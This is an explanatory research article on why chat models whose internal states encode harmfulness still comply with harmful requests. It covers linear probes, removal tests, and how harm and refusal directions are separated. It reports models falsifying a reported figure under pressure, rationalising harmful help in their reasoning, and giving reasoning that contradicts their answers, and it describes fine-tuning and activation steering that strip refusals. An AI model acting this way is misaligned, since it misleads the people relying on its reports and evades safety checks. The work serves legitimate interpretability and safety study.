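# Why language models that detect harm internally still fail to act on it

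## Probes, refusal training and the gap between them

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests and to refuse those that would help someone do harm. A very simple classifier, applied to the numbers inside the model as it processes a request, can often tell harmful requests from harmless ones, including harmful requests that the model then answers. This mismatch is called the knowing-doing gap. "Knowing" here means that a classifier can detect the harm from the model's internal numbers, and it doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything.

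In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, for instructions on how to rob a bank. It answered "I can't fulfill that request." They then trained it further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, none of which suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. After this training, the model's answer began "1. Plan the heist". The same amount of training on math word problems instead left the refusal in place. Yet in both retrained versions, a classifier that the researchers had fitted on the original model still classified the request as harmful.

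### From the request to the first word of the answer

Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also adds a chat template, a set of fixed formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. In Llama-3.1, the last formatting token is a line break.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers, and each layer changes these vectors in two steps. With h for the vector at one position, and in the notation of Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, slightly simplified, the steps are:

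h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on one position at a time. Both steps add to h without removing what was already there, so researchers use the term "residual stream" for the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

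In chat models, attention gives each position information only from itself and earlier tokens. The request's last token is therefore the first position where the model has access to the whole request. The model computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token. There, a final linear layer, called the head, turns the position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, appends it and runs the model again to get the next one.

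In the bank example, the "harmful" reading comes from the request's last token. The retrained model starts to comply a few tokens later, at the template's last token, where it produces the "1" of a numbered plan instead of the "I" of "I can't". Cao and colleagues also took a reading there, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. The bank request's score at that position fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after the Alpaca training.

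### What a linear probe measures

The classifier in this story is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states while the model itself stays unchanged. It takes the vector h from one layer and one position and computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that h had only two numbers and that fitting had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A request with the vector (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. One with the vector (0.2, 0.6) scores 0.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −1.2. Anything above zero counts as harmful.

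The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. It turns each score s into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), so that 1.5 becomes 0.82 and −1.2 becomes 0.23. It then looks for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible over K labeled requests, with y = 1 for a harmful request and y = 0 for a harmless one:

L = −(1/K) Σ [ y log σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h + b)) ]

A harmful request adds about 0.2 to the loss if the probe assigns it a 0.82 probability of being harmful, and about 1.5 if the probe assigns it 0.23. Cao and colleagues fitted one such probe for each layer and position, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and a penalty that keeps the weights small. They tested the probes on another 288 requests of each kind.

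AUROC and d′ both measure how well a probe separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separation d′ is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation.

If three harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5 and three harmless ones score −5, −4 and −3, each group has a standard deviation of 1, so d′ = (4 − (−4))/1 = 8. AUROC is 1 because the harmful request scores higher in all nine harmful-harmless pairs. If further training lowers the harmful scores to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and leaves the harmless ones unchanged, AUROC stays at 1, but d′ drops to 4.5 and a monitor with its threshold at zero misses one of the three harmful requests. If one harmful request fell to −3.5, below the highest harmless one, eight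 of the nine pairs would remain in order and AUROC would be 0.89. A near-perfect AUROC can hide a large shift in scores, which is why Cao and colleagues report both measures.

On the original chat models, their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at the request's last token. The score was this high partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. Harmfulness is decodable at that token, meaning that a specified probe can read it from the internal states, but this does not imply that the model uses it. They then applied the same probes, without refitting, to the retrained models. A frozen probe tests whether the original readout still works, whereas a newly fitted probe would show only that the information survives in some form.

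### What refusal training rewards

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on example requests paired with good answers, including refusals. Preference training then uses judgments about whole answers. Developers either train the model directly to make the better of two answers more probable, or train a reward model to score answers and use reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's scores. The combination of methods varies between models. According to developers' reports collected by Cao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 was trained with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and OLMo 2 was trained with both of these and reinforcement learning.

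Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the finished model again on data of their own. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix W in place and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, B is a thin matrix with r columns, and A is a thin matrix with r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model gave the bank-robbery answer after 200 steps of training a correction this size, applied to its attention matrices.

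All of these stages score text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward used for OpenAI's GPT-5. One reward model rates an answer's helpfulness h and another rates its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is r = h × s. With invented ratings, a detailed heist plan might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and a refusal that offers a lawful alternative 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Both ratings depend only on the prompt and the final response. An earlier, supervised stage of the same recipe also trains the model on text, including written reasoning.

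Refusal training changes a model's weights and therefore its internal states, but it doesn't directly reward the model for using any particular representation. Suppose two models refuse the same training requests, one because of a general representation of harm and the other because of a few alarming words. They receive the same reward, and they differ only on harmful requests that lack those words and harmless requests that contain them.

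Yuan and colleagues show that the wording of a request can change whether o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, answers it. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister. Researchers could include a probe's reading in the training objective. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* does this, and describes the approach as "largely unexplored".

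### Three things to compare with behavior

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between the harm that can be read from a model's internal states and the harm its behavior responds to. For requests like the bank robbery, researchers usually measure behavior by harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives the requested help.

Authors also use the term "knowing-doing gap" more loosely. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that don't call a calculator or a search engine even though their internal states indicate that they need one. Other papers compare a model's behavior with its answers to questions about the harm, or with the reasoning it writes out first, without examining its internal states. These are different measurements and can give conflicting results.

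A probe's reading comes closest to the definition. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians. A linear classifier on layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. They call this a 53-point gap. Subtracting these figures is a little odd, since AUROC measures ranking and a detection rate depends on the chosen threshold, but a discrepancy this large would remain whichever measure was used.

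Asking the model is easier and needs no access to its internals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, did it by adding a question to the request: could this user prompt cause harm? Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that had received extra training in mathematical or coding reasoning. These gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95% of 313 harmful prompts, yet labeled 95–99% of the same prompts unsafe when asked. (All the prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

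Whether a model recognizes a risk also depends on how the question is asked. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents recognized the risk more than 98% of the time when given a short abstract description of a risky action, but 78% of the time on average when shown the full record of an agent taking that action. When placed in the situation themselves, they acted safely in 13% of cases. Tang and colleagues built the tests from 328 episodes in which agents had already done something risky, so the 13% does not estimate how often agents act safely in general. Still, making the question concrete was enough to lower recognition from more than 98% to 78%, before the agents had to act.

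Whether a model can reason before acting also matters. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave a model the same dilemma in two roles, as the person who must act and as an observer judging what that person should do. In one scenario, a hospital clerk called Dana can report the true average waiting time of thirty-eight minutes, or enter twenty-nine and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. As observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct favored the honest entry. As Dana, it falsified the figure in 20 of 32 runs. However, the model reasoned in writing before choosing as observer, but had to reply with a single letter as Dana. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back toward its own judgment.

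Some models write out visible reasoning before their final answer. Yong and Bach looked at cases where a model used this reasoning to justify helping with a harmful request, for instance by assuming that someone who wanted to steal credit card data was a security tester. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful in its reasoning.

A model can also reason toward giving harmful help and then answer safely. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often reasoning and final answer give contradictory safety signals on harmful prompts. On one benchmark, the rate was 24% for a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and zero for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer was more common than the reverse, and someone who read only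 the reasoning in those cases would wrongly expect the model to comply. They attribute this mismatch to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

### Why the gap might exist

The simplest explanation is that the probe may be detecting vocabulary or tone rather than harm. In that case, the model never represented the harm and had nothing to act on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. If this fully explained the gap between detection and refusal, the gap should close when researchers test with prompts whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are harmful.

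A model may represent the harm while it processes the request but lose that information before it decides what to do. A probe at the template's last token should then do much worse than one at the request's last token, and the remedy would be to preserve the representation. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contrast this with another possibility, that the information is still present when the model decides but does not control the decision. Their example is an agent that correctly labels a tool call BLOCK and still gives that call a higher probability than the alternatives. In that case, a model could get better at recognizing harm or criticizing its own plans without changing what it does. A probe can only show that the information is present, so to test whether it controls the decision, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output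 changes with it.

Training may also have taught models a narrower rule for refusal than their internal representation supports. This explanation is compatible with weak control and could be the reason for it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) argues that OLMo-3 forms a broad representation of moral content during pretraining, while its refusal mechanism develops largely in post-training (everything after pretraining) and responds only to a narrow harm signal. The main causal test covers only OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of requests, and a looser check on Llama-3.1 suggested that its refusal rule is broader.

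The scenarios from *Principled Under Pressure* allow a cleaner comparison, because Meta and the research institute Ai2 each post-trained the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's version acts against its own judgment under pressure, but Reblitz-Richardson detected no such gap in Ai2's version, Tulu 3. The difference therefore has to come from post-training.

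## What a linear probe's score shows and how to measure the gap fairly

Every explanation so far starts from a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. But researchers train the probe on labels they chose, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned from those labels, or a quirk of the test requests. Even if the probe correctly detects information in the model, its score doesn't show whether the model uses it. Researchers studying how language models handle grammar ran into both problems years earlier, and most of today's checks come from their work.

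### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags used for parts of speech. For example, "ran" might have tag 12 wherever it appears. A probe can predict these random tags correctly only by memorizing which word has which tag.

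A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have learned almost any labeling, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

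*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for giving each word a single tag, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes pure memorization the best strategy. Harm probes need a different control anyway, because each label applies to a whole request. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) scrambled only the labels that give a direction its meaning and kept the rest of the procedure. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and evaluation awareness (a model's sense that someone is testing it), only three directions beat their scrambled versions by more than two standard deviations. The refusal scores were already close to the maximum, which left them little room to beat the control.

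A selective probe can still recover information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' word vectors, which had been pretrained on general text. When the networks started from random word vectors, both figures fell to about 63%.

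A chat model inherits far more information from pretraining than those word vectors held. That information could include harmfulness, whether or not the model's refusals depend on it.

To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and measured what changed. If u is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

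keeps everything in h except its component along u. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and a probe along u now gives the same reading for every input. Other directions may carry the same property, so they fitted a new probe to what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

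They ran the test on the last layer of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts words from their context. Two of the six properties show the contrast:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

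The probe could read both part of speech and phrase boundaries, but at this layer BERT relied only on part of speech. It may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much damage removing the property caused.

### Removal as a check on safety probes

In 2026 a "necessity check" applied the same idea to safety probes. It distinguishes three ways people use a direction u. A monitor detects harm or refusal with the score h·u. Researchers also steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of u, as in h − αu, and watch whether its behavior changes. Finally, they remove the component along u with the formula above.

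Many studies test only detection and steering. Steering shows that a large enough push along u changes behavior, but the push can work because u overlaps with another direction that affects the behavior. Removing u tests whether the behavior depends on u itself. In one removal test on Google's Gemma 2, the refusal direction was the difference between two groups' average states, and removing it raised refusals by 3 percentage points instead of lowering them. Removing a direction corrected for variation within each group lowered refusals by 17 points.

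This check was tested on only four model families and two behaviors, and it can find only linear directions. Later layers can also rebuild what researchers remove, which is called self-repair, so unchanged behavior doesn't prove that the model ignored the information. In tests on medical cases, Basu and colleagues took the 20 internal features most associated with hazards and set them, halfway through the model, to the levels typical of correctly detected hazards. None of the model's answers changed. *Interpretability without actionability* offers this kind of compensation as an explanation.

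Removal can also mislead in the other direction, by taking out something that only correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining the final step. When the removed property was part of speech, word prediction recovered fully.

### Two harm directions from one model

A removal test evaluates one direction, but the same model can yield several. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extracted harm directions from four small chat models in two ways, using the same inputs and layer. The first method used the state at the template's last token. The second used the highest value that each number in the state vector reached across the request's tokens.

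The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average. Unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly 90 degrees apart. Two ways of fitting a direction to the same readings gave results only about 9 degrees apart. Yet each direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an average AUROC of 0.99. When Llorente-Saguer removed the template-token direction from the states, the other direction's AUROC fell by at most 0.004. The same removal lowered the AUROC of a newly fitted probe at the template's last token by between 0.19 and 0.40.

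The choice of example prompts also affects the direction a probe uses. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, keeping the task text the same and varying only the announcement and its non-test counterpart. Directions from two different wordings were about 68 degrees apart on average, while those from the same wording but separate halves of the tasks were almost identical. The choice of non-test prompts could even reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of the same model, the correlation between size and score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on that choice. Researchers compute refusal directions by the same kind of subtraction, though Noël measured these angles only for evaluation awareness.

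The harmfulness direction is therefore partly a product of method, since it depends on the token position, the layer, the way of combining positions and the requests in each group. It can still reflect something real in the model. A model may well carry different signals about harm at different positions, and Llorente-Saguer's measurements can't distinguish that from a single signal measured in two ways. The second extraction is also somewhat artificial, because a vector of highest values need not occur at any position and later layers never receive it as such. A study that removes one direction and finds no change in refusals has tested only that direction, from one position and one set of requests, so it hasn't shown that refusals are independent of harm.

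### A ranking and a decision

The 53-point gap in *Interpretability without actionability* is between the probe's AUROC and the share of hazards that the model reported. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above benign cases, while the model's share reflects decisions made at a single false-alarm rate, 15.6% of benign cases. The matching figure for the probe would be the share of hazards it catches when it also flags 15.6% of benign cases.

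A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests when false alarms must be rare. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, Google's safety classifier ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of Llorente-Saguer's probes had an average AUROC of 0.98 and caught 80% at the same false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions, separates the ability to tell two groups apart from the willingness to say yes. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. With z(·) converting a share into a position on the normal curve, the standard formulas, which *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) also uses to score models' predictions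 of their own refusals, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ estimates how far apart the scores for harmful and harmless requests lie, assuming both sets are bell-shaped with equal spread, and c gives the position of the threshold. A higher c means fewer refusals. For example, an invented model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.2. After further training, it refuses 60% and 3%. Its d′ is still 2.1, but c has risen to 0.8. If the model gives the help asked for whenever it doesn't refuse, harmful compliance has doubled from 20% to 40%, even though the model separates the two kinds of request as well as before. Detecting this requires the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

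The right threshold depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a probe detects 95% of them, has a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1% of all requests are harmful. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the probe flags 95 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged requests, about 16%, are harmful. In general, with p for the share of harmful requests, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

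share of flagged requests that are harmful = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

On a test set that is half harmful, about 95% of the same probe's flags would be correct. In ordinary use, a model that refused everything this probe flagged would reject about five harmless requests for every harmful one. With the 80% detection and 1% false alarms of Llorente-Saguer's probe, about 45% of flagged requests would be harmful. Some of what looks like a failure to act on a probe's reading may therefore result from avoiding too many refusals of harmless requests, so a comparison has to hold the rate of those refusals constant.

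### What a fair comparison needs

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with models' refusals at the same false-positive rate. They gave 15 chat models harmful and harmless requests in reworded, persuasive or adversarial forms. For each model, they set the probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. Probes at the chat template's last token caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. Probes at the request's last token caught fewer harmful requests than the models refused.

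An invented breakdown that fits these figures shows where the 12-point gain could come from. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful requests, and the probe flags 26 of those plus 18 of the other 68. Any advantage for the probe has to come from the 18 requests that it flagged and the model did not refuse. Mishra and colleagues had identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and part of the gain came from refusals in other words, which the search missed. The probes at this position also tended to follow each model's own decision. Such a probe can flag a request that the model nearly refused, but not one that the model was not close to refusing.

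**A fair measurement compares detection and refusal on each request.** Average detection and refusal rates can't show whether the probe detected harm in the requests that the model answered. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports this comparison for harmful requests that three models still failed to refuse after an attempted correction. A classifier had labeled 67.8% of these requests harmful for Qwen, 50.3% for Llama, and 6.3% for Gemma. These percentages cover only the failures that remained after the correction, so they don't estimate the overall gap. But most of Gemma's remaining failures were failures of detection, which a comparison of averages could hide.

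**A fair comparison needs a clear definition of refusal.** In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, the refusal rate is 30.2% under a strict definition and 47.3% when partial help and non-responses also count. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Only the model's own refusals belong in a comparison with its internal states.

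**The harmful and harmless requests should match in source and wording.** The harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end in a full stop, and those in Alpaca almost never do. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, and stripped the punctuation before fitting any probe. On a standard set of harmful and harmless requests, Noël got 0.993 from a classifier that only counts words, and about 0.80 from length alone.

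The medical test has a similar weakness. Half of its 400 cases were real patient messages, and a physician wrote the other half. The physician's cases included 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that could only tell the physician's cases from real messages would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. Fitting a text-only classifier to the same examples as the probe shows how well the wording alone separates hazards from benign cases.

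**A fair measurement includes a control property.** Training a probe on scrambled labels shows how high a meaningless direction can score. For removal tests, a useful control is a real but irrelevant property, such as whether the request is phrased as a question. If removing that property's direction changes refusals as much as removing the harm direction does, the change isn't specific to harm.

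**Asking the model directly** about a request's intent helps show whether it understood the request. Without this question, a safe answer that came from confusion would look as if the model had recognized the harm and acted on it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models summarized a translated request's harmful goal in English and labeled its intent, separately from answering it. For languages with little training text, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to roughly 70% of the requests they had understood, and to between 54% and 64% of those they had not. The question must also be asked about harmless requests.

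Measuring behavior better can shrink a gap on its own. When Basu and colleagues improved the software that searched the model's medical answers for warnings, the detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. Their subtraction would then give a gap of 25 points instead of 53.

### Whether the model "knows"

A probe result shows that an outside classifier, fitted with human labels, can extract some information from a model. Saying that "the model knows" suggests that the model can also use that information itself. A probe could extract tense from the networks in the tense experiment, but we would not say that those networks knew the tense and failed to act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* even claims that its model "knows that it knows", because a second direction separated the hazards the model reported from those it missed with an AUROC of 0.81. But a model's internal states produce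 its answers, so we would expect those states to help predict the answers.

Defenders of the stronger wording can reply that causal tests can supplement probes. If shifting a model's activations along a direction changes its answer to whether a request is harmful, and random shifts of the same size don't, then the model uses something along that direction to judge harm. Zhao and colleagues ran tests of this kind. Such a result answers much of the objection, but only for the direction and models tested. A direction that controls a model's stated judgment may still have no effect on whether it refuses.

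A probe's score alone shows only that harm is decodable from the model's activations. It is reasonable to say the model recognizes the harm if it also answers correctly when asked directly whether a request is harmful, on both harmless and harmful requests, and if changing the activations along the probe's direction changes that answer.

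## Where a model recognizes harm and where it forms a refusal

Early work on refusal did not separate recognizing harm from refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's average internal state on harmful requests and subtracted its average state on harmless ones, measuring both at the template tokens that follow the request. In every model, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

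The added direction may have produced that answer by making the model treat yoga as harmful, or by making it refuse and then give the usual excuse. The subtraction can't show which happened, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

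### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds. They had noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when they deleted the template tokens after the request, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. But the request's last token already has access to the whole request, so they compared it with the template's last token to see what changes between the two.

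They used plain requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal training), and sorted them into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model accepted it. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones served as reference groups. For each of the other requests, they measured which reference group its internal state was closer to. One version of this measure is

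s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where μ₁ is the average state for refused harmful requests and μ₀ the average for accepted harmless ones. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a positive s means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one. The two remaining groups changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
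|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The states therefore grouped by harm at the first position and by the model's response at the second. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighboring tokens. The request's last token was the only position where both groups clustered by harm in every model they tested.

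They raise an objection to their own reading of the second position. If the model mistook the accepted harmful requests for harmless ones and the refused harmless requests for harmful ones, the states at the template's last token would group this way even if those states represented harm. Clustering can't rule this out, so they changed the internal states directly.

### Changing the model's judgment

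To get a harmfulness direction, they took the average state for harmful requests at the request's last token and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

v = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Zhao and colleagues computed the refusal direction at the template's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the harmfulness direction was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately, since Llorente-Saguer found that two directions for harm alone can be 73 degrees apart when they come from different positions. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between types of risk than the refusal direction did.

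Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the models' activations on harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. Refusals alone therefore couldn't show whether the two directions did different things. Testing that required a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different answers.

In their reply inversion task, the prompt states what the user wants and then asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm should now give the agreeable answer, while one that is merely inclined to refuse should say "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

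| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb request with the refusal direction added is the most informative case. The direction seems to produce "No" by favoring words that models use when refusing, not by making the model judge that making a bomb could not cause harm. The same direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so it is unlikely to work by making requests seem safer. The cake request is less informative because the model already said "No" without the refusal direction.

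A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. In this task, the reported refusal rate is the share of "No" answers. If the refusal direction produces a "No" where a real refusal would mean not answering, it may not control refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. They think it makes words associated with refusal more likely, and that the meaning of those words depends on the context. They agreed it would be interesting to learn whether models also represent the idea of declining. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, some steered answers would decline and others would say something like "No".

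The objection narrows the claim about refusal but doesn't affect the evidence about harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers as if their judgment of harm had changed. The refusal direction may only be a tendency to begin with certain words, but that would still be enough to stop a model from helping.

Later attempts to repeat the test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson steered Qwen2.5-14B along a harmfulness direction and reversed 33% of its answers. The same method reversed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly toward "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore good for some models but doubtful for Llama-3.1, one of the most studied.

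The separation is also incomplete in at least one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that the model's directions for harm, refusal and instructions held partly overlapping information, and that the amount of overlap depended on the layer. Other work still uses the two positions, including *HARC* (2026), a training method that links the harm and refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harm signal and found that the signal barely changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

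### Detected in the middle layers, refused in the late ones

A chat model that refuses a request in English will sometimes answer it in Hindi or Tamil. It may not recognize the harm in the other language, or it may recognize it and still fail to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, investigated this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers, most of which send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, instead of one large MLP. Their test set paired 100 harmful requests with similar harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages.

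A probe identified the language of a request with 99.6% accuracy in layer 1, 40% in layer 11 and 96% in the last layer, while guessing would give 17%. The middle layers thus hold much less information about language, and the harm directions for the different languages nearly coincide there. In layer 11, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.95 among Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The harm signal was stronger in English, where the distance between the average harmful and harmless states was 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

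Kompella and Mahajan then computed a refusal direction by comparing the model's states when it refused with its states when it complied. The cosine between this direction and the harm direction was at most 0.10 in every layer. The difference between the refusing and complying states grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, which they take as a sign that the model forms the refusal in its late layers. This growth exaggerates the effect, because all vectors in this model's last layer tend to be unusually long.

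Their steering tests give better evidence about timing. They added the harm direction in layer 10 at each step of the model's output. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size led to refusals of about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the same harm direction at the same strength led to refusals of 93% of harmful requests in layer 8, 47% in layer 12 and 29% in layer 14. The harm signal evidently has to be present before about layer 12 to have much effect.

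The late refusal direction closely tracked whether the model refused, but adding it changed at most one case in five. By contrast, adding the directions that Arditi and colleagues found could produce refusals.

According to two methods of tracing each component's contribution, the expert networks in the last layer produce the refusal, while attention in the same layer counteracts them. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the attention's contribution, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless requests. So on many of these harmful requests, the expert networks were already promoting refusal, and attention was suppressing it.

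The experts associated with harm also differ more between languages in the late layers. In layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In layer 18, at most two were. This could explain why the model detects harm in all six languages but refuses more often in some than in others, although it is only a correlation.

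### How much of the harm signal refusal depends on

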